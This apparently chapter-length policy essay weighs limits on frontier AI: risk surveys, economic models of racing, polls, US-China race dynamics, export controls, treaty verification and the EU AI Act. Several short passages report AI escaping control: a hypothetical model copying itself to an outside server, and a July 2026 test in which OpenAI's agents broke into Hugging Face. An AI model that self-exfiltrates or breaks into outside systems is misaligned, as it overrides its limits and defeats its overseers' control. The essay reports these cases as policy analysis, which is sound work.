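There is still no sign that most researchers want to slow down. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and almost 40 percent thought developers of the most advanced systems should slow down, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is too small to show a real change from 2023.

In May 2024, the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Bengio chairs on behalf of about 30 governments, recorded broad agreement that existing models could not escape human control. It also recorded disagreement about whether later models might, how soon, and how hard this would be to prevent. The February 2026 edition still found that expert opinion varied widely.

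Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody should base a legal threshold on such figures. But a government that refuses to use them must still decide what to do, and allowing development to continue also rests on an assumption about the risk. Grace and colleagues similarly defend their survey as one set of educated guesses to use alongside other evidence. The *Science* paper's proposed rules partly avoid the problem, since they would depend on what a model can do rather than on a forecast made years earlier.

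### Counting the gains that limits would delay

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, wrote in October 2023 that slowing AI down would cause preventable deaths, which he called a form of murder. His argument deserves more serious consideration than the accusation. Around 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths.

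One reply to the objection that limits would delay medical cures is that extinction would prevent those cures entirely. Another is that many medical AI tools are specialised programs that most proposed limits would not affect. This second reply is weaker if the largest benefits come from the same very general systems that worry Bengio.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which appeared in an economics journal the following year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed the gains against the danger. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by a rate g each year, but also carries a yearly probability δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

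δ × v(c) ≤ g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss from extinction and the right side is the gain from growth. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000 on typical estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6 today. v rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, five times the usual American growth rate, and tries two values of δ that he calls "completely made up". If δ is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and society should stop immediately. If δ is 1 percent, society should continue until v reaches 10.

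How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years, over which the chance of extinction adds up to

1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33 percent

When γ is 2, the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

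His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society can adopt AI and face a one-time probability δ that everyone dies at once, or it can do without AI and keep growing at 2 percent a year. It should take the gamble only if δ is below

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

Welfare is the total well-being of everyone alive now and in the future, with later years counting for less. With γ at 2, his formula gives 325 units without AI and 341.7 with it, so the highest acceptable risk is about 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350, because at that value of γ the well-being people can get from consumption has an upper limit, and Americans are already fairly close to it.

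The results change a great deal if AI also halves the death rate, which would extend life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in the model:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Andreessen's argument is therefore much stronger about medicine than about wealth. In the model, a death from cancer and a death in an AI catastrophe count as the same loss, so preventing enough cancer deaths can justify risking a catastrophe. Giving more weight to the distant future sharpens the contrast. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk then falls to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length, but rises to 91 percent if AI extends them.

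The survey medians of 5 and 10 percent are above the 4.9 percent cutoff and far below the 29 percent one. Whether the typical researcher's estimate justifies stopping could therefore depend on whether AI will double human lifespans, which nobody knows. The comparison is rough because the survey also counted permanent disempowerment and most of its questions had no deadline.

Jones says he has not answered whether to shut AI down. He leaves out safety research, which might make it worth waiting until the risk has fallen. He also models a single gamble, with a choice between AI now and no AI at all. This overstates the losses from a temporary pause, because people would still get most of the benefits afterwards. An extension of his model, written for effective altruists, considers such pauses. Its author found a coding error in August 2025, and in the corrected version pausing is better in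 some cases. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would accept less risk than his table allows.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, offered a different argument in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society learns only gradually whether a new technology will prove disastrous, and industries that have adopted it cannot easily go back. Gradual adoption is therefore best, starting where mistakes would do the least damage and speeding up if no disaster appears. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption.

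The argument for gradual adoption supports restrictions on use more than restrictions on training. A hospital or power company could wait to adopt AI while developers kept improving their models. But gradual adoption would offer little protection against a stolen model or one that escaped from a laboratory.

Neither model contains evidence about how dangerous AI is or whether a given law would reduce the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting also depends on learning about the risks in the meantime. If the first clear warning is the catastrophe itself, years of safe use will have been falsely reassuring. A country that waits might also leave the dangerous work to a less careful rival.

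### Public consent

Another argument for limits is that companies should not gamble with people's lives without their permission. In a December 2026 interview with the Associated Press, Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, compared the attempt to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17 percent chance of death, close to the mean estimate in the AI Impacts surveys. People might reasonably refuse such a risk whatever the benefit, especially if someone else imposes it on them.

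In polls, Americans have consistently favoured slower AI development. In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 72 percent preferred slowing AI development and 8 percent preferred speeding it up. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes a second poll that September, in which 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence.

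The AI Policy Institute favours caution, so it had a reason to ask questions that would produce cautious answers. But pollsters without that motive have found much the same. In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI development. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent called it "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

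Some of the larger majorities for caution owe a lot to how the poll questions were worded. The 2025 Axios Harris poll asked whether companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, or move quickly and risk mistakes. Even though the second option mentioned mistakes, 23 percent chose it, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. A December 2025 poll asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to manage risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a split of about 80 to 20 in favor of the careful approach. Because each option included a reason, the poll cannot show whether people were choosing the speed or the reason.

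The AP-NORC question avoids this problem, but "too fast" can mean many things. Respondents were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. One of them, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was self-driving trucks. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reported that 71 percent of people surveyed a year earlier had worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. A compute cap would do little for someone who fears losing a job to a model that already exists.

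The public is also divided over who should regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee it, 26 percent the states and 24 percent Congress. Yet in the first YouGov poll, 82 percent had said they did not trust technology executives to regulate it.

Public discussion in 2024 often skipped the question of what to forbid. That September, Debating Matters, a student debating programme run by an American and a British educational organisation, published a study guide for the motion *Humanity should fear advances in artificial intelligence* (2024). The guide covers jobs, driverless cars, autonomous weapons and superintelligence, and presents LeCun's warning against "scaring people away" alongside Nick Bostrom's fear of an intelligence explosion. A student could win the debate by arguing that AI will cause unemployment, without taking a position on licences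 or a pause.

Later pollsters came closer to asking about a limit. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in September 2026. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, but many wanted to slow it down. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A law that slowed only American companies would make it difficult to satisfy both preferences.

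## Whether democracies can hold back while rivals do not

The wish to stay ahead of China also motivated the strongest objection to limits in 2024. If democracies restricted themselves and China did not, a law meant to make AI safer might let a dictatorship build the most powerful systems first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case at book length that June in *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that whoever first built superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and compared it to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner argued that billions of automated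 researchers could do decades of weapons development in a few years, so a country one or two years behind might be as helpless as Iraq was. He also warned that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, because robot soldiers would never mutiny.

Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on this thesis. This gave him a financial stake in the race, though it doesn't make him wrong.

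Altman published a shorter version in the Washington Post in July. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*, quotes him as writing that the world would get either AI led by the United States and its allies or authoritarian AI, and that "there is no third option". He wanted better security, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. Fourteen months earlier he had suggested to the Senate that the government might license powerful models, but he did not include licensing among these four steps.

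Altman told Axios (2024) that Washington was not treating the matter seriously enough. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for safety laws, agreed with him about cybersecurity and export controls in *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024) but found the rest of his op-ed inadequate. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, GZERO Media noticed an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

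In October, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The members would secure their chip supply, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making tools away from adversaries. They would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even hostile governments found it better to accept the bargain.

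This is a serious argument against a pause or a compute cap that applies only to American companies, but not much of one against a reporting duty, which gives China very little.

### A race between two countries

A small example shows why holding back is hard. Two countries can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth 20, and a catastrophe, which would hit both, is worth 0. If both hold back, they develop AI slowly and share the gains, which is worth 70 to each.

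Suppose that racing alone carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If both countries race, they cut more corners, so the risk is 20 percent, and each has an even chance of winning. The middle column below shows the expected payoffs. The last column shows them for a case where racing is much more dangerous, with a 40 percent risk if one country races alone and 60 percent if both do.

| What the countries do | Racing is fairly safe | Racing is very dangerous |
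|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 70 each | 70 each |
| One races alone | 90 for the racer, 18 for the other | 60 for the racer, 12 for the other |
| Both race | 48 each | 24 each |

If racing is fairly safe, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 48 each, although they could have had 70 each by holding back. A promise to hold back would not last, because whoever broke it would gain 20.

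If racing is very dangerous, a country that breaks a promise of mutual restraint lowers its own payoff from 70 to 60, so restraint is stable. This holds once the risk of racing alone passes 30 percent. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race too, since its payoff is then 24 rather than 12. Two governments that both fear the danger can therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other to stop. If only one fears it, both will race, because the other races regardless and the fearful one knows it.

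Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because he expects that any government worried enough about superintelligence to sign one would also understand how much winning is worth. In the example, suppose the evidence that raises the estimated danger to 40 percent also raises the estimated value of winning to 200. Racing alone is then worth 120, and restraint fails again.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, built at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, of n teams racing to develop AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. When e is 0, they don't care who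 wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, they settle on

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or on complete safety if the result is 1 or more. At that level no team gains by being slightly more or less careful. With μ at 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
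|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In the model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of rivals' progress. A team that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead, while one that knows nothing has less to react to. Aschenbrenner's essay described to both governments how much was at stake and how close the contest could become, which is the sort of information that makes teams in the model less careful.

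The percentages are illustrative, and no team in the model can choose to stop. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams could escape the trap by merging, sharing discoveries or building enough trust to agree on more safety than any of them would choose alone.

### How large the American lead is

The further ahead a country is, the more it can hold back. In 2023 *Regulate or Compete?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Navigating AI Risks, argued that Americans might believe they were in a tight race when they weren't. China's best alternative to ChatGPT was plainly worse, and its government seemed willing to restrict its own companies. A regulatory campaign in 2021 had cut the value of Chinese technology firms by a trillion dollars, and draft rules would make AI companies liable for what their chatbots wrote. The article concluded that the United States had room to adopt safety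 rules even if they slowed innovation.

Aschenbrenner accepted much of this a year later. He thought Chinese models were at best as good as those from second-tier American labs, and noted that Yi-Large, which seemed about as good as GPT-4, came out more than a year later. But he expected the gap to close if the Chinese government decided to compete seriously. In ten years China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Huawei's AI chips cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. And security at American labs was so poor that China could steal their algorithms.

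In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts R1's training compute at around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the usual estimate for GPT-4.

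R1 undermined the belief that a shortage of chips would keep Chinese developers years behind, though it did not put China ahead. The famous training cost of under $6 million covered only the final run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left out research, staff and chip purchases. Opponents of limits could now say that the United States no longer had a large enough lead to be cautious. Supporters could answer that the United States had been racing all along, with no pause and no licensing law, and that China had kept up anyway.

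Later estimates still put the lead at a matter of months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes about seven months, a figure taken from Luke Emberson of Epoch AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Such estimates are mostly based on models that companies have released, so they are weak evidence of what each side keeps for internal use.

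### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to lead in AI partly so that it could slow down later. He thought that during an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems were rapidly building better ones, it might have to delay for six months or divert much of its computing power to safety research. In his view, a two-year lead would make this possible, but a lead of only two months would leave "no margin at all for safety".

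*Racing to the Precipice* contains a formula for the same idea. When every team's capability is public, the leader can choose a safety level of

s = lead ÷ e

without the second team finding it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With full enmity, a lead of 0.3 pays for a safety level of 0.3. If enmity is only half as great, the same lead pays for 0.6. Better relations with a rival are therefore worth as much as doubling the distance to it.

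Starting with a seven-month lead, the United States would be one month ahead after the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute first requested, and five months behind after a one-year pause. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers have learned a good deal from American ones and would lose some speed if the leader stopped publishing research and releasing models. Aschenbrenner himself observed that an earlier Yi model had essentially copied the design of Meta's Llama 2. Still, a lead of a few months cannot be expected to last through a pause of several years.

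No single American company can use the country's lead to slow down. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Google or Anthropic would pass it long before DeepSeek did. American developers could use the lead to be more cautious only if a rule bound all of them at once, so the race argument is partly an argument for federal limits.

Theft can also quickly erase a lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses RAND's five-level scale for the security of AI companies. At the third level a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at the fifth it can resist the most capable governments. According to Belfield, no company had reached the third level. Aschenbrenner feared that American labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within one or two years. Strict security rules would slow research somewhat, but people on both sides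 of this argument can support that limit.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark rejected the strategy as flawed and contrary to American interests. He thought that nobody was on course to learn how to control superintelligence in time, in which case neither the winner nor the loser of the race would keep control. Aschenbrenner's answer is that a lead gives a country time to learn. That would be more convincing if the lead were two years. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for the industry to pace itself.

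### Limiting the rival's chips

Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making tools or model parameters abroad, offer a way around the dilemma by slowing rivals down. The first major AI controls came in October 2022, when the Biden administration barred American companies from selling China the best AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and much of the equipment for making its own.

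The rule depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia promptly designed versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, and sold those instead. The government banned them a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20, which was weak at training models but good at running them. In mid-2024 Aschenbrenner was puzzled that China could still buy Western high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The government restricted it that December. A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule", which capped chip sales to most of the world and required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

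The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Its policy towards China kept changing. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April, agreed to allow them again in July, and soon asked for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent. The Commerce Department had refused such sales by default, but in January 2026 it began to consider them case by case. Officials argued that China would otherwise build its own chips and stop depending on American ones. That may be true, but allowing the sales is hard to reconcile with the claim that the race is too close for safety rules at home.

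R1 is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appeared. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits of the first rule, and its founder complained in 2024 that his problem was the supply of chips rather than money. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. *Regulate or Compete?* went too far in claiming that they "all but guarantee" that China could not train the next generation of models.

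Export controls could also make a later treaty harder to verify. Governments can track AI chips today because a handful of companies make them. Navigating AI Risks warned in a footnote that controls might encourage a supply chain with no American involvement, which inspectors would find much harder to track.

### Agreements that both sides could check

Few advocates of long limits think the United States could sustain them alone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley say directly that it could not, and add that even a joint American and Chinese halt would fail without global enforcement, because the next country would catch up, probably in a couple of years.

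Treaty designs have become more detailed since the drafts of 2023. In October 2024 Miotti and three co-authors published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass national laws, including a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and then build international institutions to check each other's compliance.

Belfield would start from existing controls. An International AI Agency would check whether each country regulated its developers properly, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Only countries that passed could import the best chips. This would reward governments for joining and punish them for staying out, though it would work less well on a country that could make its own chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with an international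 network of AI safety institutes that would audit large models and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable.

Scher and colleagues go furthest. Their draft of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another like R1, possibly for decades.

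The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes cheating easier to hide. This is meant to stop better methods from making the compute limit useless. It is a large step, because most proposals do not restrict the publication of ideas, and many scientists would resist it.

To enforce the limit, governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, 16 of them would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years, so a small hidden cluster could break the rules, but only slowly.

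Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to check whether chips were running old models or training new ones. Belfield describes a less intrusive check, in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to a chip picked at random. A late reply suggests the chip is busy with undeclared work, without revealing what the work is. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists mechanisms inside the hardware, such as a built-in cap on operations, a licence that the owner must renew, and fixed groups of chips that cannot join into a larger cluster. It notes that not all of these are ready to use.

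Many steps in producing AI chips involve only one to three companies, while Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of nuclear-related good on the main export control list. Chips should therefore be easier to monitor than those goods.

Inspections don't have to be perfect. In the two-country example where racing was fairly safe, a cheater could get 90. Suppose that inspectors catch cheating early in a share d of cases, and that the other country then races too, so the cheater gets only 48. Cheating is worth

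90 − 42d

which is less than 70 once d is above 48 percent. In the version with high danger and a prize of 200, inspectors would have to catch about two cheaters in three. They could not save the agreement if both governments thought racing was fairly safe and winning was worth 200, since each would then prefer an open race to restraint.

### Where such an agreement could break

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a treaty is "breakout", in which one side secretly races to take the lead. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals because each still had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little. If both had gone down to zero, a handful of hidden warheads would have been decisive. He thinks AI is like the second case, because a lead of a few months could become permanent.

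The MIRI draft reduces this danger by keeping hidden clusters small, but it protects less against a country that leaves openly. Members may keep their existing models, so a country that left could resume advanced AI development with those models and all the chips it had placed under monitoring.

Punishment would range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a forbidden project. Those threats might work on a small country but are much less credible between two nuclear powers, and Finke assumes that signatories would comply with a treaty mainly to protect their reputations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. Refusing could cause trouble even if a government had nothing to hide, because its rival couldn't be sure of that.

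Better training methods are a slower threat. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a run of 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes 27 times as much compute today. At the high end, this would happen in about ten months. Governments would have to either keep lowering the threshold, which would bring ever more small projects under control, or restrict the research itself.

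Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. MIRI's proposals include regular interviews with scientists, and Barnett hopes that a secret programme would be noticeable because few people can advance the frontier. That is plausible while people do most of the research, but interviews will reveal much less if AI systems take it over.

Limits on training are far more useful before a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 or more chips to train a frontier model, but someone with a copy can run it on a few. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett wants governments to build the monitoring now, even if they have not decided to restrict anything.

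Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and many benefits of better AI, and that inspections could expose secrets. They also admit that the political will for it does not exist. They think a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these losses and risks. Someone who believes the chance is one in a thousand could accept every technical detail and still reject the plan.

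### What happens when the limits end

A treaty also needs a way to end. Finke looked at arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified the conditions for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mostly explain how a single country can leave. If an AI agreement had a fixed end date, companies that expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to race. If a council of experts decided when to end it, governments might reject the council's judgement or refuse to join in the first place.

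He recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, set up at the start, would specify when development could safely resume. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could withdraw early with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. Most of the international agreements he compares it with require longer notice. The right to withdraw weakens any treaty, but fewer governments would sign without it.

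Critics of a pause, including the AI researcher Nora Belrose in September 2023, fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Chips and methods would keep improving while large training runs stopped, so when the runs resumed, developers might have less time to notice new dangers than if they had advanced steadily.

The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If chips and training methods kept improving at the yearly rates that Bengio and colleagues gave, then after a two-year pause on large runs the same budget would buy

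(1.4 × 2.5)² ≈ 12

times as much effective training compute. If companies had also saved enough money to spend nine times as much at once, which matches two years of tripling budgets, the jump would be about 110-fold. That is no further than they would have gone in two years without the pause, but they would cover the distance in one step.

If the agreement also stopped research on training methods, only the improvement in chips would remain, and the jump from the same budget would be about twofold. Less drastic measures would help too, since methods would probably improve more slowly without large runs to test them on, and Finke expects a treaty to raise its compute limit gradually. Belrose's objection is therefore a good one against a short pause in which companies keep buying chips and doing research, but it is much weaker against MIRI's draft, which avoids the problem by restricting far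 more.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have discussed AI but have not come close to such a treaty. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the same month a congressional commission recommended that the United States try to build human-level AI first, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

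After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

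A channel for reporting incidents could help make limits on what either country may train possible, although it would not impose any itself. In the two-country example, restraint lasted only when both governments believed that racing was very dangerous. Reports of real accidents might persuade them of that sooner than a draft treaty would, if each side is willing to tell the other about its own accidents.

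## Europe, Britain and Canada, the rules of 2024 and what became of them

The European Union already had a law, the AI Act of 2024, while the United States and China were still arranging to talk. The act puts legal duties on any company that sells a frontier model in Europe. Britain promised a narrower law in July 2024, and Canada had been debating one since 2022, but neither country passed one.

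### How frontier models came under the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI by its uses, banning a few (such as social scoring by governments), setting strict rules for "high-risk" ones (such as choosing whom to hire), and mostly leaving the rest alone. A model that could screen job applicants, write poems and explain chemistry did not fit any of these categories. In June 2023 the European Parliament therefore voted to add duties for "foundation models", the usual name in Brussels for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

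France, Germany and Italy tried to take those duties back out that November. In a joint paper reported by TechInformed, they argued that "the AI Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". IBM had told the US Senate nearly the same thing in May. The three countries proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. According to Agence Europe, developers would have published data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias tests. A European body would have drawn up guidelines, and companies would have had some leeway over penalties.

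Two start-ups had much to gain from this. Mistral, in Paris, was less than a year old, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was both an adviser and a shareholder. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced about $500 million in funding. The companies argued that strict rules on models would hold back young European developers trying to catch up with American ones. They had a point, because the fixed costs of compliance are a smaller burden for large companies. But dropping the duties would have moved some of the compliance work to even smaller companies. A firm that built a hiring tool on GPT-4 would still have had to show that the tool was safe, without any right to information about the underlying model.

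Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have some duties, but only those with the most powerful models would have the heavy ones. The three governments got their codes of conduct, but as a way to show compliance with the law rather than to replace it. The compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably made the deal easier, because at the time only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini seemed to exceed it.

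According to outside estimates, Mistral soon passed the threshold with at least one of its 2024 models. In February 2024 the company also announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had often been told that Europe needed independent champions.

According to European Sources Online, the Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, the member governments followed on 21 May, and the EU published it on 12 July. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to punish violations began a year later.

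### What developers have to do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

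Because this is only a presumption, a developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the deadline can fall while the model is still training. The text in force since July 2026 keeps the original threshold.

*Article 55* sets out the duties for these models. The developer must:

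- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers.

The last duty is the one that people who want to win the race with China also ask for.

The reporting duty may miss some useful warnings. The Act's definition of a serious incident, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. It does not obviously cover a near miss, such as a model's failed attempt to copy itself to an outside server.

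The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict access to the European market, which could cost a company more than the fine.

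The Act requires reporting and testing, and lets officials take a dangerous model off the market after its release. It does not require permission to train or release a model, and it sets no cap on compute.

### The exemption for research

The EU's AI Act contains clear exemptions for research, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that Europe restricts it. The Act does not apply to models that exist solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The preamble cites respect for the freedom of science as a reason, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that prototyping before release is exempt. A professor in Turin can publish a better training method, and on a plain reading, a company in Paris could train a model with 10^27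 FLOP and study it for years without any obligations to the AI Office.

The claim has a little truth for companies that intend to sell their models. They have to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use, so they must start planning for the Act while they are still building, which takes some time and money away from research. A company might also decide that selling in Europe is not worth the trouble. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe because regulation there was too unpredictable. Meta objected mainly to privacy law, and its decision kept a product from Europeans but did not stop its research.

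The Act is less clear about models that a company uses internally and never sells. It covers AI systems that a company "puts into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. Some legal scholars conclude that the Act applies to internal use unless the only purpose is scientific research. But according to the preamble, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. A company that runs its unreleased models only in California is also not using them in the Union.

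This uncertainty became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the American company Hugging Face during a test. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The wording that protects the professor in Turin may therefore also exempt some of AI companies' riskiest work.

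### The Code of Practice and the first year of enforcement

The Act gives little detail on how to assess or reduce a systemic risk, so the Commission asked independent experts, Bengio among them, to write a Code of Practice. The Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Under its safety chapter, a company decides in advance how much risk it would consider unacceptable from weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, and releases it only after judging the risks acceptable and sending the AI Office a report. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model, and ten for a death.

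This is very similar to responsible scaling, the companies' alternative to a pause, except that a regulator sees the documents. Miotti had objected that no outsider could hold Anthropic to its policy. The AI Office can at least ask a company why it ignored its own framework, but the company still decides what level of risk is unacceptable.

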